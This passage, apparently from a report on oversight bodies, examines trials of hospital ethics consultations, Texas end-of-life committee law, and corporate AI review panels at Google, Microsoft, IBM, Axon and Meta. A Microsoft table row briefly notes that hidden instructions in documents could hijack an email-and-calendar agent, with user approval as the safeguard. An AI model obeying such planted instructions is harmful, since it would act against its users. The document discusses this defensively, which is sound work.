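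Outside members are also unsure whom they should represent. Boards often include them to speak for research participants, but many saw their main task as giving an ordinary person's view. In a 1986 survey, representing participants ranked fairly low among their priorities. Some British members could not say clearly whether they counted as experts or lay people.

A clearer role might help non-scientists on ethics boards speak up, since people who feel like experts are more likely to interrupt a surgeon. One study compared these non-scientists with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of the people being studied. The non-scientists thought they lacked expertise, while the community advisers saw themselves as experts on their own communities. The role alone may not explain the difference, because people choose which kind of group to join.

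Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence on which mix of members makes a board most effective. If an institution appoints one outsider, gives that person no clear task and lets the board vote when the outsider is away, it meets the federal requirement without giving up much control.

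## Whether hospital ethics consultations change treatment decisions

Like the Zurich committee that reviewed the Reddit experiment, most clinical ethics committees can only advise. The effect of advice is easier to test than the effect of compulsory approval, because a hospital can offer advice to some patients and not to others without breaking any rule on review. Researchers have done this in at least four randomised trials, all in intensive care. Such trials are rare for any kind of ethics body.

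### From request to recommendation

Suppose a woman on a ventilator cannot speak for herself. Her daughter wants the doctors to continue treatment, but her son is sure she would have hated it. A nurse who has heard them argue asks for an ethics consultation.

In *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) surveyed a national sample of general hospitals in 2017 and 2018. At every hospital with an active consultation service, anyone involved in a case could request a consultation. Only 2% of services required the treating doctor's permission first. About 55% had to notify the doctor, but only 25% had to notify the patient or the surrogate, the person who decides on the patient's behalf.

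A team of about four people usually handles a case. Doctors and nurses made up almost half of those who did this work, and professional ethicists made up 2%. Of everyone doing the work, 8% had completed a fellowship or degree in bioethics, while 41% had learned on their own without formal supervision.

The team reads the woman's medical record and talks to the people involved. About 91% of services regularly spoke one-to-one with staff, and 70% did so with patients or relatives. Fewer than half regularly held a meeting that included the family.

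*Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, describes four steps that most consultations share. The participants describe the case, define the conflict, discuss the values at stake and reach a recommendation. In this case, the team might find that the son and daughter agree about what their mother valued but have heard different forecasts from different doctors. A meeting with one doctor who explains her chances could then settle the dispute.

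On average, the ethics services that Fox and colleagues surveyed recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable options in 50%, and made no specific recommendation in 4%. The family and doctors then decide what to do.

### The trial in seven hospitals

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the largest of the four trials in *JAMA* in 2003. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* describes its design and results. Nurses in the adult intensive care units of seven American hospitals looked for patients whose treatment had caused a conflict over values or was about to. Sometimes staff thought further treatment was futile and the family disagreed, while in other cases staff disagreed among themselves or relatives could not agree on who should decide.

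A computer randomly assigned 278 patients to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. The treating doctor could decline the offer, and staff could still request a consultation for a patient in usual care. As a result, 211 patients in the offer group (76%) and 77 in the usual-care group (28%) had a consultation.

According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the trial, the consultants explained the issues in plain ethical terms, drawing on hospital policy, published guidance and the law. They considered the patient's medical condition, values and quality of life. If the parties agreed, the consultants helped them act on the agreement, and if not, they looked for ways to resolve the dispute.

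The researchers compared patients by the group the computer had assigned them to, whether or not they had a consultation. The main results cover only patients who died in hospital.

| Average among patients who died in hospital | Offered a consultation | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital | 8.7 | 11.6 | 3.0 fewer |
| Days in intensive care | 6.4 | 7.9 | 1.4 fewer |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.5 | 8.2 | 1.7 fewer |
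| Days of artificial nutrition and hydration | 7.4 | 8.4 | 1.0 fewer, not statistically significant |

In the group offered consultations, 173 patients died (63%), compared with 156 in usual care (58%). This difference was not statistically significant either.

Uday Nanavaty, the intensive care doctor who wrote the Relias Media commentary, worried that so many patients had received the other group's care that it was hard to credit the results to consultation. But consultations in the usual care group would normally make the two groups more alike, so they are more likely to have hidden part of an effect than to have created one.

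### Why the trial counted days before death

Schneiderman and colleagues wanted to reduce what they called nonbeneficial treatment, meaning life-sustaining treatment for patients who did not survive to leave hospital. Nobody would want to shorten a week on a ventilator that gets a patient home, but the researchers reasoned that the same week had done no good if the patient died in hospital.

Comparing only the patients who died weakens the protection that randomisation gives, because a consultation may affect who dies. Suppose 58 of 100 patients in usual care die, after an average of eight days in intensive care. Another 100 similar patients have consultations, which make no difference to the 58 who would have died anyway. Five others would have recovered with more treatment, but their families agree to stop it after two days, and they die. The average stay among patients who died is then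 about 7.5 days in the consultation group.

The average stay among the 63 patients who died is now (58 × 8 + 5 × 2) / 63, or about 7.5 days. It has fallen by half a day, although the consultations caused five deaths and did not shorten intensive care for any patient who would have died anyway.

The death rates in this example are close to those in the trial, where the difference may have been due to chance. Even if consultations caused all the extra deaths, those deaths would explain only about a third of the 1.4-day reduction in intensive care. So the offer of a consultation probably shortened intensive care for some patients who would have died anyway.

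The size of the reduction is less certain. Schildmann and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 fewer days to half a day more, although the trial's own test had found a statistically significant difference. Different methods can give different answers about length of stay because a few patients stay far longer than the rest.

### Three smaller trials

Schneiderman's group had already tested consultations in a trial of 70 patients at one hospital, published in 2000. Among patients who died, those offered a consultation spent an average of nine fewer days in intensive care. In each group, 21 of the 35 patients died, so a difference in the number of deaths can't explain the result. But the trial was small, and the larger one found a much smaller reduction.

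In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues (2013) tested a more active approach. An ethicist visited patients who had been in intensive care for five days, without waiting for anyone to report a conflict. Among those who died, the median stay in intensive care was the same in both groups. Time on a ventilator and time in hospital did not differ significantly.

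Schildmann and colleagues suggest that the ethicist may have made no difference because the visits were automatic, whereas Schneiderman's consultants saw patients only after nurses had identified a conflict. This is plausible, since most families in the trial had no dispute for the ethicist to resolve. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit for the minority who did.

In *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (2014), Chen, Chu and colleagues randomised 62 patients in three surgical intensive care units in Taipei for whom doctors or nurses had requested a consultation. They reported lengths of stay for all the patients, which avoids the problem of comparing only those who died.

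| Trial | Patients | Deaths: consultation group and usual care | Difference in intensive care stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | 70 | 60% and 60% | 9 fewer days among patients who died |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | 551 | 63% and 58% | 1.4 fewer days among patients who died |
| Andereck and colleagues | 384 | 32% and 25% | None among patients who died |
| Chen and colleagues | 62 | 79% and 72% | 13 fewer days among all patients |

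The first two rows compare averages and the last two compare medians.

In the Taipei trial, the median hospital stay was 25 days in the consultation group and 70 days in usual care. From the time the conflict arose, the medians were 7 and 21 days, so much of the 45-day gap had probably built up before the researchers randomised anyone. The 14-day gap is a fairer measure because a consultation can't shorten the time before anyone asks for it, but with so few patients, chance may have put more of the long-stay cases in one group.

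Chen and colleagues also reported that 28 of 33 cases in the consultation group ended in consensus, compared with 7 of 29 in usual care. However, they defined consensus differently in the two groups. In usual care, the family and staff had to agree on a treatment goal, while in the consultation group someone only had to follow one of the options the consultant had suggested. The second definition may have been easier to meet, so the comparison is poor evidence that consultation settles disputes.

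### The Cochrane review and later evidence

Schildmann and colleagues searched for controlled studies published up to September 2018 and found only these four trials. They rated the certainty of the evidence "very low" for every outcome. Only the 2003 trial reported how the researchers generated the random assignments. That trial and the Andereck trial enrolled fewer patients than planned.

None of the trials directly measured the outcomes that the reviewers considered most important, including distress among staff and relatives, patients' involvement in decisions, and quality of life. The Taipei trial came closest by counting how often consensus was reached.

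Across all four trials, patients in the consultation groups were 10% more likely to die in hospital, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% less likely to 23% more likely. Chance could explain the difference. If it is real, consultants may have helped patients avoid treatment they did not want, or families may have given up too early. The trials did not record what the patients wanted, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

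*Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* (2019), a broader meta-analysis, pooled trials of several kinds of help for people making decisions on a patient's behalf, including ethics consultation. Among patients who died, this help shortened intensive care stays by about two days. Among all patients, the estimated reduction was less than a day and could have been zero. Death rates were nearly the same with and without the help, so extra deaths are unlikely to explain the shorter stays.

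Reviewers disagree about how much to trust such results. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, an overview of earlier reviews, cites an analysis in which ethics consultation shortened intensive care stays by 1.2 days, and rates that evidence as moderate to high quality. Cochrane's lower rating is more convincing because there were few trials and their results varied widely.

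Newer work has added little evidence from trials of ethics consultation alone. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a 2026 meta-analysis, still includes the two larger American trials but groups them with palliative care consultations. Crico, Sanchini and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* that it remained unclear whether these committees help staff with difficult cases.

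A hospital in southern Taiwan has made ethics consultation compulsory before staff withdraw life support. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,150 of its patients from 2013 to 2020. Among those with neurological conditions, average time on a ventilator fell from 22 days in the first two years to 15 in the last three. The average time from consultation to withdrawal of treatment fell from 5.0 days to 2.6.

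Every patient in the study had a consultation, so there was no comparison group. Taiwan had also just changed its law on end-of-life care, and intensive care may have improved in other ways. The falling figures are therefore weak evidence for the policy.

The hospital's arrangement also gives the consultation team unusual influence. Taiwanese law requires two specialists to judge whether a patient is terminally ill, and the ethics team's leader sometimes served as the second. The same doctor could then advise the family and help determine whether the patient met the medical requirement for stopping treatment.

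### Better decisions or only earlier ones

If doctors stopped treating a woman on a ventilator three days earlier, the trials would count this as a reduction in nonbeneficial treatment, whatever she had wanted. Stopping earlier would respect her wishes if she had wanted to avoid a long death in hospital. But if she had wanted to stay alive until her sister arrived from abroad, those three days could matter more to her than any others.

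Schildmann and colleagues question the label for this reason. In *Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of 48 studies, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) note similar objections from within the field. They point out that doctors and hospitals may value an outcome that patients and families do not. In a commentary, Nanavaty recalls a dying woman's mother who asked, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?"

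The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reports that a later analysis of the 2003 trial found treatment costs about $5,000 lower per patient among those who died after being offered a consultation. When Schildmann and colleagues combined these figures with those from the Andereck trial, the difference disappeared. Even a reliable saving would be a poor sign of ethical quality, because a hospital could also save money by pressing families to stop treatment.

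A better test would compare the treatment patients received with what they wanted. Schildmann and colleagues propose using wishes that patients wrote down in advance, but this would work for only a minority. In the Taiwanese hospital, about 4% of patients had a written advance directive, and 22% had expressed a wish about end-of-life care. For the others, researchers would have to rely on relatives, who may be involved in the dispute.

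Based on the trials, ethics consultations can probably change how long doctors continue treatment when there is already a conflict, but it is unknown whether the resulting decisions were better.

### What uptake and satisfaction measure

The number of decisions a consultant changes can differ from the number of times doctors follow the consultant's advice. Suppose a consultant recommends stopping treatment in 20 cases and the doctors stop in 19. If they had already planned to stop in 17 of those, the consultant changed two decisions. A second consultant whose advice is followed in only 10 of 20 cases, but who changes the doctors' plans in all 10, has five times the effect.

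Uptake of the consultant's advice is even weaker evidence of influence when the consultant offers a range of options, as happens in about half of American cases, because almost any reasonable decision may fall within the range. To measure the effect on decisions, researchers would need to ask the doctors and the family before the consultation what they intend to do.

In the 2003 trial, 92% of the staff and 87% of the patients and relatives interviewed after a consultation rated it helpful. Fewer, about eight in ten staff and seven in ten relatives, agreed with the decision that followed. More than a quarter of each group found the process stressful. The interviews covered only cases with a consultation, so they don't show whether people would have been less satisfied without one.

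Andereck and colleagues asked staff, as well as patients and relatives, how satisfied they were with care in general. When the ethicist had been involved, staff gave high ratings slightly more often (86% against 81%), while patients and relatives gave them less often (75% against 84%). Both differences could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a service that pleases staff also pleases families.

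A doctor may be satisfied with a poor consultation. Chen and colleagues point out that doctors may like the service because the consultant adopted their suggestion. Families may dislike a good consultation because it led to a decision they did not want. Satisfaction can show whether people felt heard, which matters in itself, but not whether the advice was sound or changed anything.

### Three consultations a year

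Fox and colleagues found that 86% of American general hospitals had an ethics consultation service, but the median service had handled only three cases in the previous year. The median was also three in their 2000 survey. About 14% of services had handled none in the previous year.

Large hospitals account for most consultations. The median was 32 cases a year in hospitals with at least 500 beds and one in hospitals with fewer than 100. The estimated national total rose from 35,000 cases in 2000 to 68,000 in the later survey. American hospitals admit more than 30 million patients a year, so the later total is roughly one consultation for every 500 admissions. The consultation figures come from one informed person at each hospital, who probably answered from memory.

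A committee that is rarely consulted, for example three times a year, can directly change only a few treatment decisions. It may also affect care through teaching or by writing policies, and doctors may handle a dispute more carefully because they know a nurse can call the committee.

The 2003 trial suggests that many conflicts never reach an ethics service, so a hospital with few consultations may still have many conflicts. Nurses had identified a conflict for every patient in the usual-care group, and staff could request a consultation for any of them, but only 28% had one. Some of the other conflicts may have ended without help, and taking part in a trial may have affected which patients staff referred.

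Who feels able to request a consultation probably matters too. In the Taipei trial, nurses made 13 of the 16 requests that involved a disagreement among staff, and senior doctors made three. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may not have noticed these disagreements or seen them as a problem. If nurses in another hospital were afraid to bypass a doctor, its committee might never hear of such cases.

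Low use also gives consultants little practice. The median American service had seven people taking part in consultations, so in a hospital with three cases a year, some might see only one or two. In 2000, 28% of hospitals formally evaluated their service, but this later fell to 19%, so most have no systematic way to find out whether the consultants' advice changes decisions.

### When Texas made the committee part of the law

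The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 gave hospital committees a much stronger role. It requires an ethics or medical committee to review a doctor's refusal to follow a patient's advance directive, or a treatment decision made by or for the patient. The House Research Organization, which analyses bills for Texas legislators, notes that the law also sets out how the hospital must try to transfer the patient.

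If the daughter in the earlier example insisted on the ventilator and the doctor considered it inappropriate, an ordinary ethics team could only advise them. If a Texas committee agreed with the doctor, the 1999 law required the hospital to keep treating the woman for 10 days while it helped look for another hospital willing to take her. If no hospital would take her, it could withdraw the ventilator over her daughter's objection, unless a court allowed more time.

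The committee's independence matters more when it has this power. The treating doctor could not sit on the committee, but colleagues from the same hospital could.

Texas did not require hospitals to report these reviews until 2023, so there is no official statewide record of how often committees sided with doctors before then. Even a high rate of agreement would be hard to interpret, because doctors might have asked for review only when they had a strong case.

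The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) reports that virtually everyone involved in end-of-life decisions had expressed frustration with the law. After hundreds of hours of negotiation between medical and patient groups, legislators passed a revision, House Bill 3162, which took effect in September 2023.

The revision kept the committee's formal role but lengthened the period for finding another hospital from 10 days to 25 and gave families more notice of the committee's meeting. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, it also bars members from considering a disability the patient had before admission unless the disability is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate.

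*Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 166.054* now requires hospitals to report these cases to the state, including how long the patient had been in hospital when the family received notice of the review and whether the committee met. The state publishes only combined figures that don't identify patients or hospitals.

The first annual report, Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025), covers September to December 2023 and records no submissions. Hospitals have 180 days after notifying the family to submit a report, so even a hospital that gave notice on the day the new law took effect had until late February 2024. The lack of submissions is therefore not evidence that disputes were rare, and the report doesn't show how committees decided them.

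## Product review panels at technology companies

Unlike the hospital committees in Texas, product review panels usually have only the powers that their companies give them. Most of what outsiders know about these panels comes from press reports of a few decisions at Google, Microsoft, IBM, Axon and Meta. Those decisions concern ordinary products and customers, since AI laboratories mostly send their most capable models to separate safety committees.

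### Refusals at Google and IBM

In 2021, Reuters interviewed the people in charge of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM about projects their panels had stopped or restricted. Google's cloud business, which sells computing and AI tools to other companies, had a committee called Lemonaid that reviewed possible deals. Its members were about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers.

In September 2020, a financial firm wanted Google's help with an AI system that would decide whom to lend to. Google's cloud unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but in October Google's review committee voted unanimously against the deal. Members concluded that the system, which would have to learn from past data, could repeat old discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

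Lemonaid, which had turned down three similar proposals over the previous year, now adopted a policy of declining all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem. The unit's head of responsible AI and a counterpart in sales had both wanted a general ruling. Once salespeople know about such a rule, they stop bringing in lenders, so the committee's refusals don't include the deals the rule deters.

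This is the clearest reported case of a panel blocking something the business wanted. The unit had other reasons to refuse, though. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a biased system could have exposed Google's customer to lawsuits, and a cautious lawyer might also have stopped the deal. The customer could also have gone to another supplier, in which case the refusal changed Google's decision without protecting borrowers.

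Google also had a company-wide panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, the Advanced Technology Review Council. In 2020 it held back new services that read emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate the same expression with different feelings. A second cloud committee, Iced Tea, then blocked 13 planned emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, from a tool for sorting photos.

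The tool, which Google released in 2015 before it had these committees, already labelled faces as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. One of them, Iced Tea, put the four labels under review in 2021, and Google staff told Reuters that the company might soon drop them. Google's documentation still listed all four in 2025. The objection about culture applies to sorrow as much as to embarrassment, but dropping sorrow would have taken away a label customers already had.

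Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board, made up of about 20 department leaders, declined because manual checks would serve the same purpose with less intrusion on privacy. Six months later, IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service, so the client's system might not have lasted long even if the board had approved it.

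### Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews

Microsoft's best-known case in the Reuters account ended in a conditional release. The company had developed software that could copy someone's voice from a short sample, which could help people who had lost their speech but could also be used to fake a politician's statements. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel debated the software for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fully released the software in February 2021, on condition that staff verify the speaker's consent and that a team with specially trained members approve each purchase.

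The panel is part of a larger review programme. Employees must report an AI system if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A team of specialists then sets requirements for the project, and the highest-stakes cases also go to the panel.

Microsoft's programme received over 900 submissions between 2019 and the end of 2023, including 300 in 2023, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at over 1,900, with more than 450 in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI that acts with some autonomy, such as agents that operate a computer, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

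These figures are counts of submissions, so a project that Microsoft abandoned is counted the same as one that gained a disclaimer. The best public evidence about outcomes is a set of case studies that Microsoft chose.

| Product | Main concern | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Impression, which drafts summaries of radiology reports | A summary may not match the radiologist's findings | Off by default; a radiologist must review and sign off every draft |
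| Copilot Voice, a spoken chatbot | It could imitate a real person | Microsoft blocks speech that strays too far from the voices on offer |
| Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars | Hidden instructions in a document could hijack it | The user must approve messages and changes, unless they did so in the original request |
| Copilot Health, a chatbot for medical questions | Users leave out important details | It asks follow-up questions |

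Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the first two cases. All four safeguards affect risk, so these projects look reshaped, but it is less clear that the reviewers caused the changes. Hospitals would probably have required a radiologist to sign off on an AI summary anyway. Copilot Voice ran on an OpenAI model, and OpenAI had described a very similar block on imitated voices in August 2024, two months before Microsoft launched the product.

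Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that Microsoft said it had also declined to build and deploy some applications. In 2019, Brad Smith said the company had refused a California law enforcement agency's request for face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras because errors would have led police to stop innocent women and members of minorities more often.

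According to a 2023 Microsoft policy paper, the review programme sat under a Responsible AI Council chaired by Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and a board committee sat above the council. Smith and Scott still led the council in 2026, when Scott was also executive vice president of AI. Their involvement gives reviewers access to people who can stop a product. But Lu (2026), in *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution*, sees an obvious tension when the executive responsible for AI growth also oversees its ethics.

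### Google's external council

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 to advise on difficult issues such as facial recognition. Employees and outsiders objected to some of its members, especially Kay Coles James, president of a conservative think tank, for her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

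Google closed its outside panel before it had reviewed any products. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade point out in *How Can We Know if You are Serious* (2025) that, if the panel had survived, its unpaid members would have met four times a year and made recommendations that Google's teams were free to ignore. The episode therefore doesn't show whether outsiders would have changed Google's decisions, but it is good evidence of how easily a company can close a panel that exists only by its own choice.

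### The risk assessment for Bard

In April 2023, the *New York Times* reported that two reviewers on Google's Responsible Innovation team had tried to stop the release of Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT, because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, the team's director, Jen Gennai, took their assessment to a superior, then removed the recommendation against release and played down the risks.

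Gennai disputed this, saying that reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against releasing Bard because it was an experiment, and that the edits had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks to consider. Google told Bloomberg that senior leaders from product, research and business had made the decision. They approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers, and Google opened Bard to some users in the United States and Britain that March.

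Whether the reviewers had any effect depends on why the launch was limited. Their warnings may have persuaded the senior leaders to be careful, but the leaders also had a commercial reason for caution. The month before, a factual error in a Bard advertisement had contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in the market value of Google's parent company.

Gennai had also been one of Reuters's sources on the 13 blocked emotions. The same team had seen a refusal succeed for a minor feature of a photo tool, but holding back Google's competitor to ChatGPT was much harder while Microsoft was adding a chatbot to its search engine. In January 2024, *Wired* reported that Google was splitting up the Responsible Innovation team and moving part of it into another department.

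### Axon's Taser-equipped drones

Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police. Its AI Ethics Board consisted of a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The board could only advise, but for several years Axon often took its advice. In 2019, the board advised against putting face matching on Axon's body cameras, and the company then said it would not do so.

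In May 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a pilot of Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later, Axon announced that it was developing the weapon for schools and other places where mass shootings might occur. The board had never evaluated that use, as members who resigned noted in the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*.

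Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, compared the drones to fire sprinklers, which limit a disaster even if they can't prevent it. Barry Friedman, a law professor who sat on the board, said Smith's call for public discussion was "really just jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that the board had influenced some of Axon's decisions "for a time".

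Balsamo (2022) reported for the Associated Press, in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, that Axon halted the project the same day. The vote had not prevented the announcement, but the resignations probably helped bring about the pause. Many other people had condemned the plan by then, so the pause can't be credited to the members alone. Resigning was also a form of pressure they could use only once.

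The following year Axon bought a company that makes military drones, according to The Markup. It also set up a new advisory council on ethics and equity. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon described the test as early research rather than a product launch, and face recognition had become more accurate since 2019. Even so, the old board's best-known success had lasted about six years, and the members who had argued for it had left.

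### Meta's chatbot guidelines

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out rules for what the company's chatbots could say. Under the rules, they could hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

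Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages about children, which a spokesman called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers.

In the reports on Bard and Axon, executives went ahead despite reviewers' objections, whereas at Meta the reviewers themselves approved the document. More power to refuse would have helped only if someone had wanted to use it. The same was true of the commercial board that voted 7–0 to approve the fictitious surgical device. It is not public whether any Meta reviewer objected to the passages, or how closely the staff read them in such a long document.

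NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for product changes. Until then, human assessors generally had to approve a change before launch. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said people would still handle new and complex issues.

An automated check might catch some things that tired reviewers miss. But a questionnaire that the product team fills in depends on what the team thinks to mention, so it may miss risks the team has overlooked.

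### Who had the final say

| Panel | Who had the final say | What has become of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Lemonaid and Iced Tea | The committees, by Google's account | Unclear |
| Google: Advanced Technology Review Council | Its members, who were top executives and engineers | Unclear |
| Google: external council | Google | Google dissolved it after nine days in 2019 |
| Google: Responsible Innovation team | Senior leaders, in the case of Bard | Google began splitting it up in 2024 |
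| Microsoft: Sensitive Uses | Reviewers set requirements, under a council led by two top executives | Still operating in 2026 |
| IBM: AI Ethics Board | The board, made up of department leaders | IBM still described it on its website in 2025 |
| Axon: AI Ethics Board | Axon's management | Nine of 12 members resigned in 2022, and Axon later set up a different council |
| Meta: staff who approved the chatbot rules | Legal, policy and engineering staff | Meta planned in 2025 to automate most product risk reviews |

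The panels whose refusals were followed included managers or executives. Axon's outside advisers and Google's two Bard reviewers were more willing to oppose a launch, but they had no power to stop it. This pattern suggests a trade-off between authority and independence, but it may just reflect the stakes, since it is easier to turn down a single customer's request than to block a product the chief executive has publicly promised.

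### Which cases reach the public

The companies' own ethics chiefs described all the vetoes in the 2021 Reuters account, and people unhappy with the decision supplied the Bard story. Both kinds of source choose which refusals or failures to disclose and have a reason to pick striking examples.

Two review panels can have the same public record even if one changes far more projects than the other. Suppose panels at two companies each review 400 projects a year and block five. The first also makes important changes to 80 projects, and executives overrule it once. The second changes nothing else, and executives overrule it 40 times. If each company tells reporters about two refusals, and an employee at each leaks one case in which executives overruled the panel, the public records look the same, even though the first panel affected 85 projects and the second only five.

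The documented cases show that company panels have blocked and reshaped products, and that executives have sometimes gone ahead despite objections. The cases don't establish how often either happens. They provide even less information about routine approvals, some of which may have allowed harms that nobody traced back to a review.

Mistaken refusals are also very hard to detect. An AI credit model might have approved some borrowers whom human lenders turned down for lack of a credit history. If so, Lemonaid's policy kept those people from getting loans, and they would have had no way of knowing it.

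### What company ethics staff say

Interviews avoid part of this problem because researchers can promise anonymity and ask about routine work. For a study published in 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 technology employees, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Their companies had between 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees.

According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), product teams could often avoid the ethics staff because the staff had no authority to insist on a review. Other teams consulted them so close to launch that there was time for only a few of the necessary fixes. When ethics staff asked for a delay, the manager in charge sometimes refused. Much depended on how well the ethics staff got on with a particular product team.

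Some companies had a more formal process, in which the product team filled in an impact assessment early on. If the product was for a sensitive purpose, such as bail or sentencing, ethics staff could stay involved until release. Ali preferred this approach but warned that teams might check off the easy fixes and ignore the harder questions.

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. Eight described a board that reviewed algorithms, and five of those boards could decide whether a project went ahead.

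| Sector | Boards described | Boards that could stop a project |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | 3 |
| Finance | 2 | 2 |
| Technology | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 1 | 0 |

Banks have long had to control the risks of their financial models, so a board for AI fits easily into their existing system. In finance, a low-risk model could get approval almost at once, while a complex one might take between two weeks and a month. One health organisation's process could take more than a year for a tool used with electronic health records. When asked what makes internal governance of AI work, ten of the 17 interviewees mentioned fitting it into existing bodies or methods. Six mentioned support from leaders, with one saying, in effect, that people care if their boss does.

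The most common obstacle was a tension between responsible AI and profit, which thirteen interviewees described. Seven said that colleagues saw the reviews as a burden because they slowed development. Several worried that ethics staff would be vulnerable in a downturn. Preventing a failure leaves little visible evidence, and the usual measures of an engineer's output don't capture it.

Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. Their evidence is mostly interviewees' opinions. Boards counted reviews, approvals or overdue problems, but nobody could name a threshold for success. One person in finance treated the absence of public failures as a sign that the board worked, though a careless company can also avoid public failures for years by luck. The study included only one board from a technology company, so it also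 can't establish how common powerless boards are in that industry.

A board may never hear about some of the problems it was meant to catch. Lu describes an ongoing survey of 533 AI practitioners in four countries, who often noticed problems early but dealt with them informally rather than through official channels. Similarly, many conflicts over treatment in American hospitals never reach the ethics service.

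### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of ethics washing when they advertise a commitment to ethics without doing enough to act on it. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens beyond a few notorious cases. In a study of 1,704 American public companies, they found that insincere ethical language predicted weaker social performance, though less strongly where companies faced closer monitoring. They studied what companies say in general and did not test whether having an ethics panel makes a difference.

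Biddle and colleagues concentrate on one form of ethics washing, the symbolic ethics office. Such an office may have thoughtful members who give good advice, but it does not change what the organisation does. An office is more than symbolic, on their account, only if it has power, and they borrow three conditions for power from organisation theory:

- It helps the organisation to cope with uncertainty, for example about how the public or regulators will react to a product.
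- Other people could not easily do its job.
- Its work is central, so that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation's main business.

Google's external council would have failed the third condition because its members were outside the company, met rarely and had no role in product development. Engineers would hardly have noticed its closure. A committee such as Lemonaid comes closer to meeting the condition because it reviewed deals before the company accepted them.

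Most panels will struggle to meet these conditions unless the company faces consequences for ignoring them. Biddle and colleagues suggest three sources of pressure: customers and campaigners, governments, and people the company depends on, such as major investors or highly skilled staff. All three can fade. For example, a campaign may run out of money, or an executive who cares about ethics may have a bonus that depends on sales.

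The third condition is too strict as a test of whether a panel changes decisions. Axon kept selling cameras and Tasers after most of its board resigned, so the board was not central in the sense the condition requires. Yet the board had helped keep face recognition off those cameras for years. Biddle and colleagues accept that a weak office can do some good, but they would still call it performative.

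An office can also be powerful without doing much for ethics. A company might need its ethics office to complete legal paperwork before it can sell a product in Europe, but the office could approve everything it receives. Biddle and colleagues recognise this problem, describing some offices that have real power but too few staff, others that waive their own rules when a deadline is close, and others that help to cover up misconduct.

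They propose asking the company whether the office has the right to refuse a project or demand substantial changes, and whether it has ever used that right. They would also ask whether other teams comply, what the office's budget is, who can dismiss its members, and whether former employees may criticise the company freely. Lu similarly recommends that boards of directors ask for the name of the person who can stop a high-profile launch, and when that person last did so.

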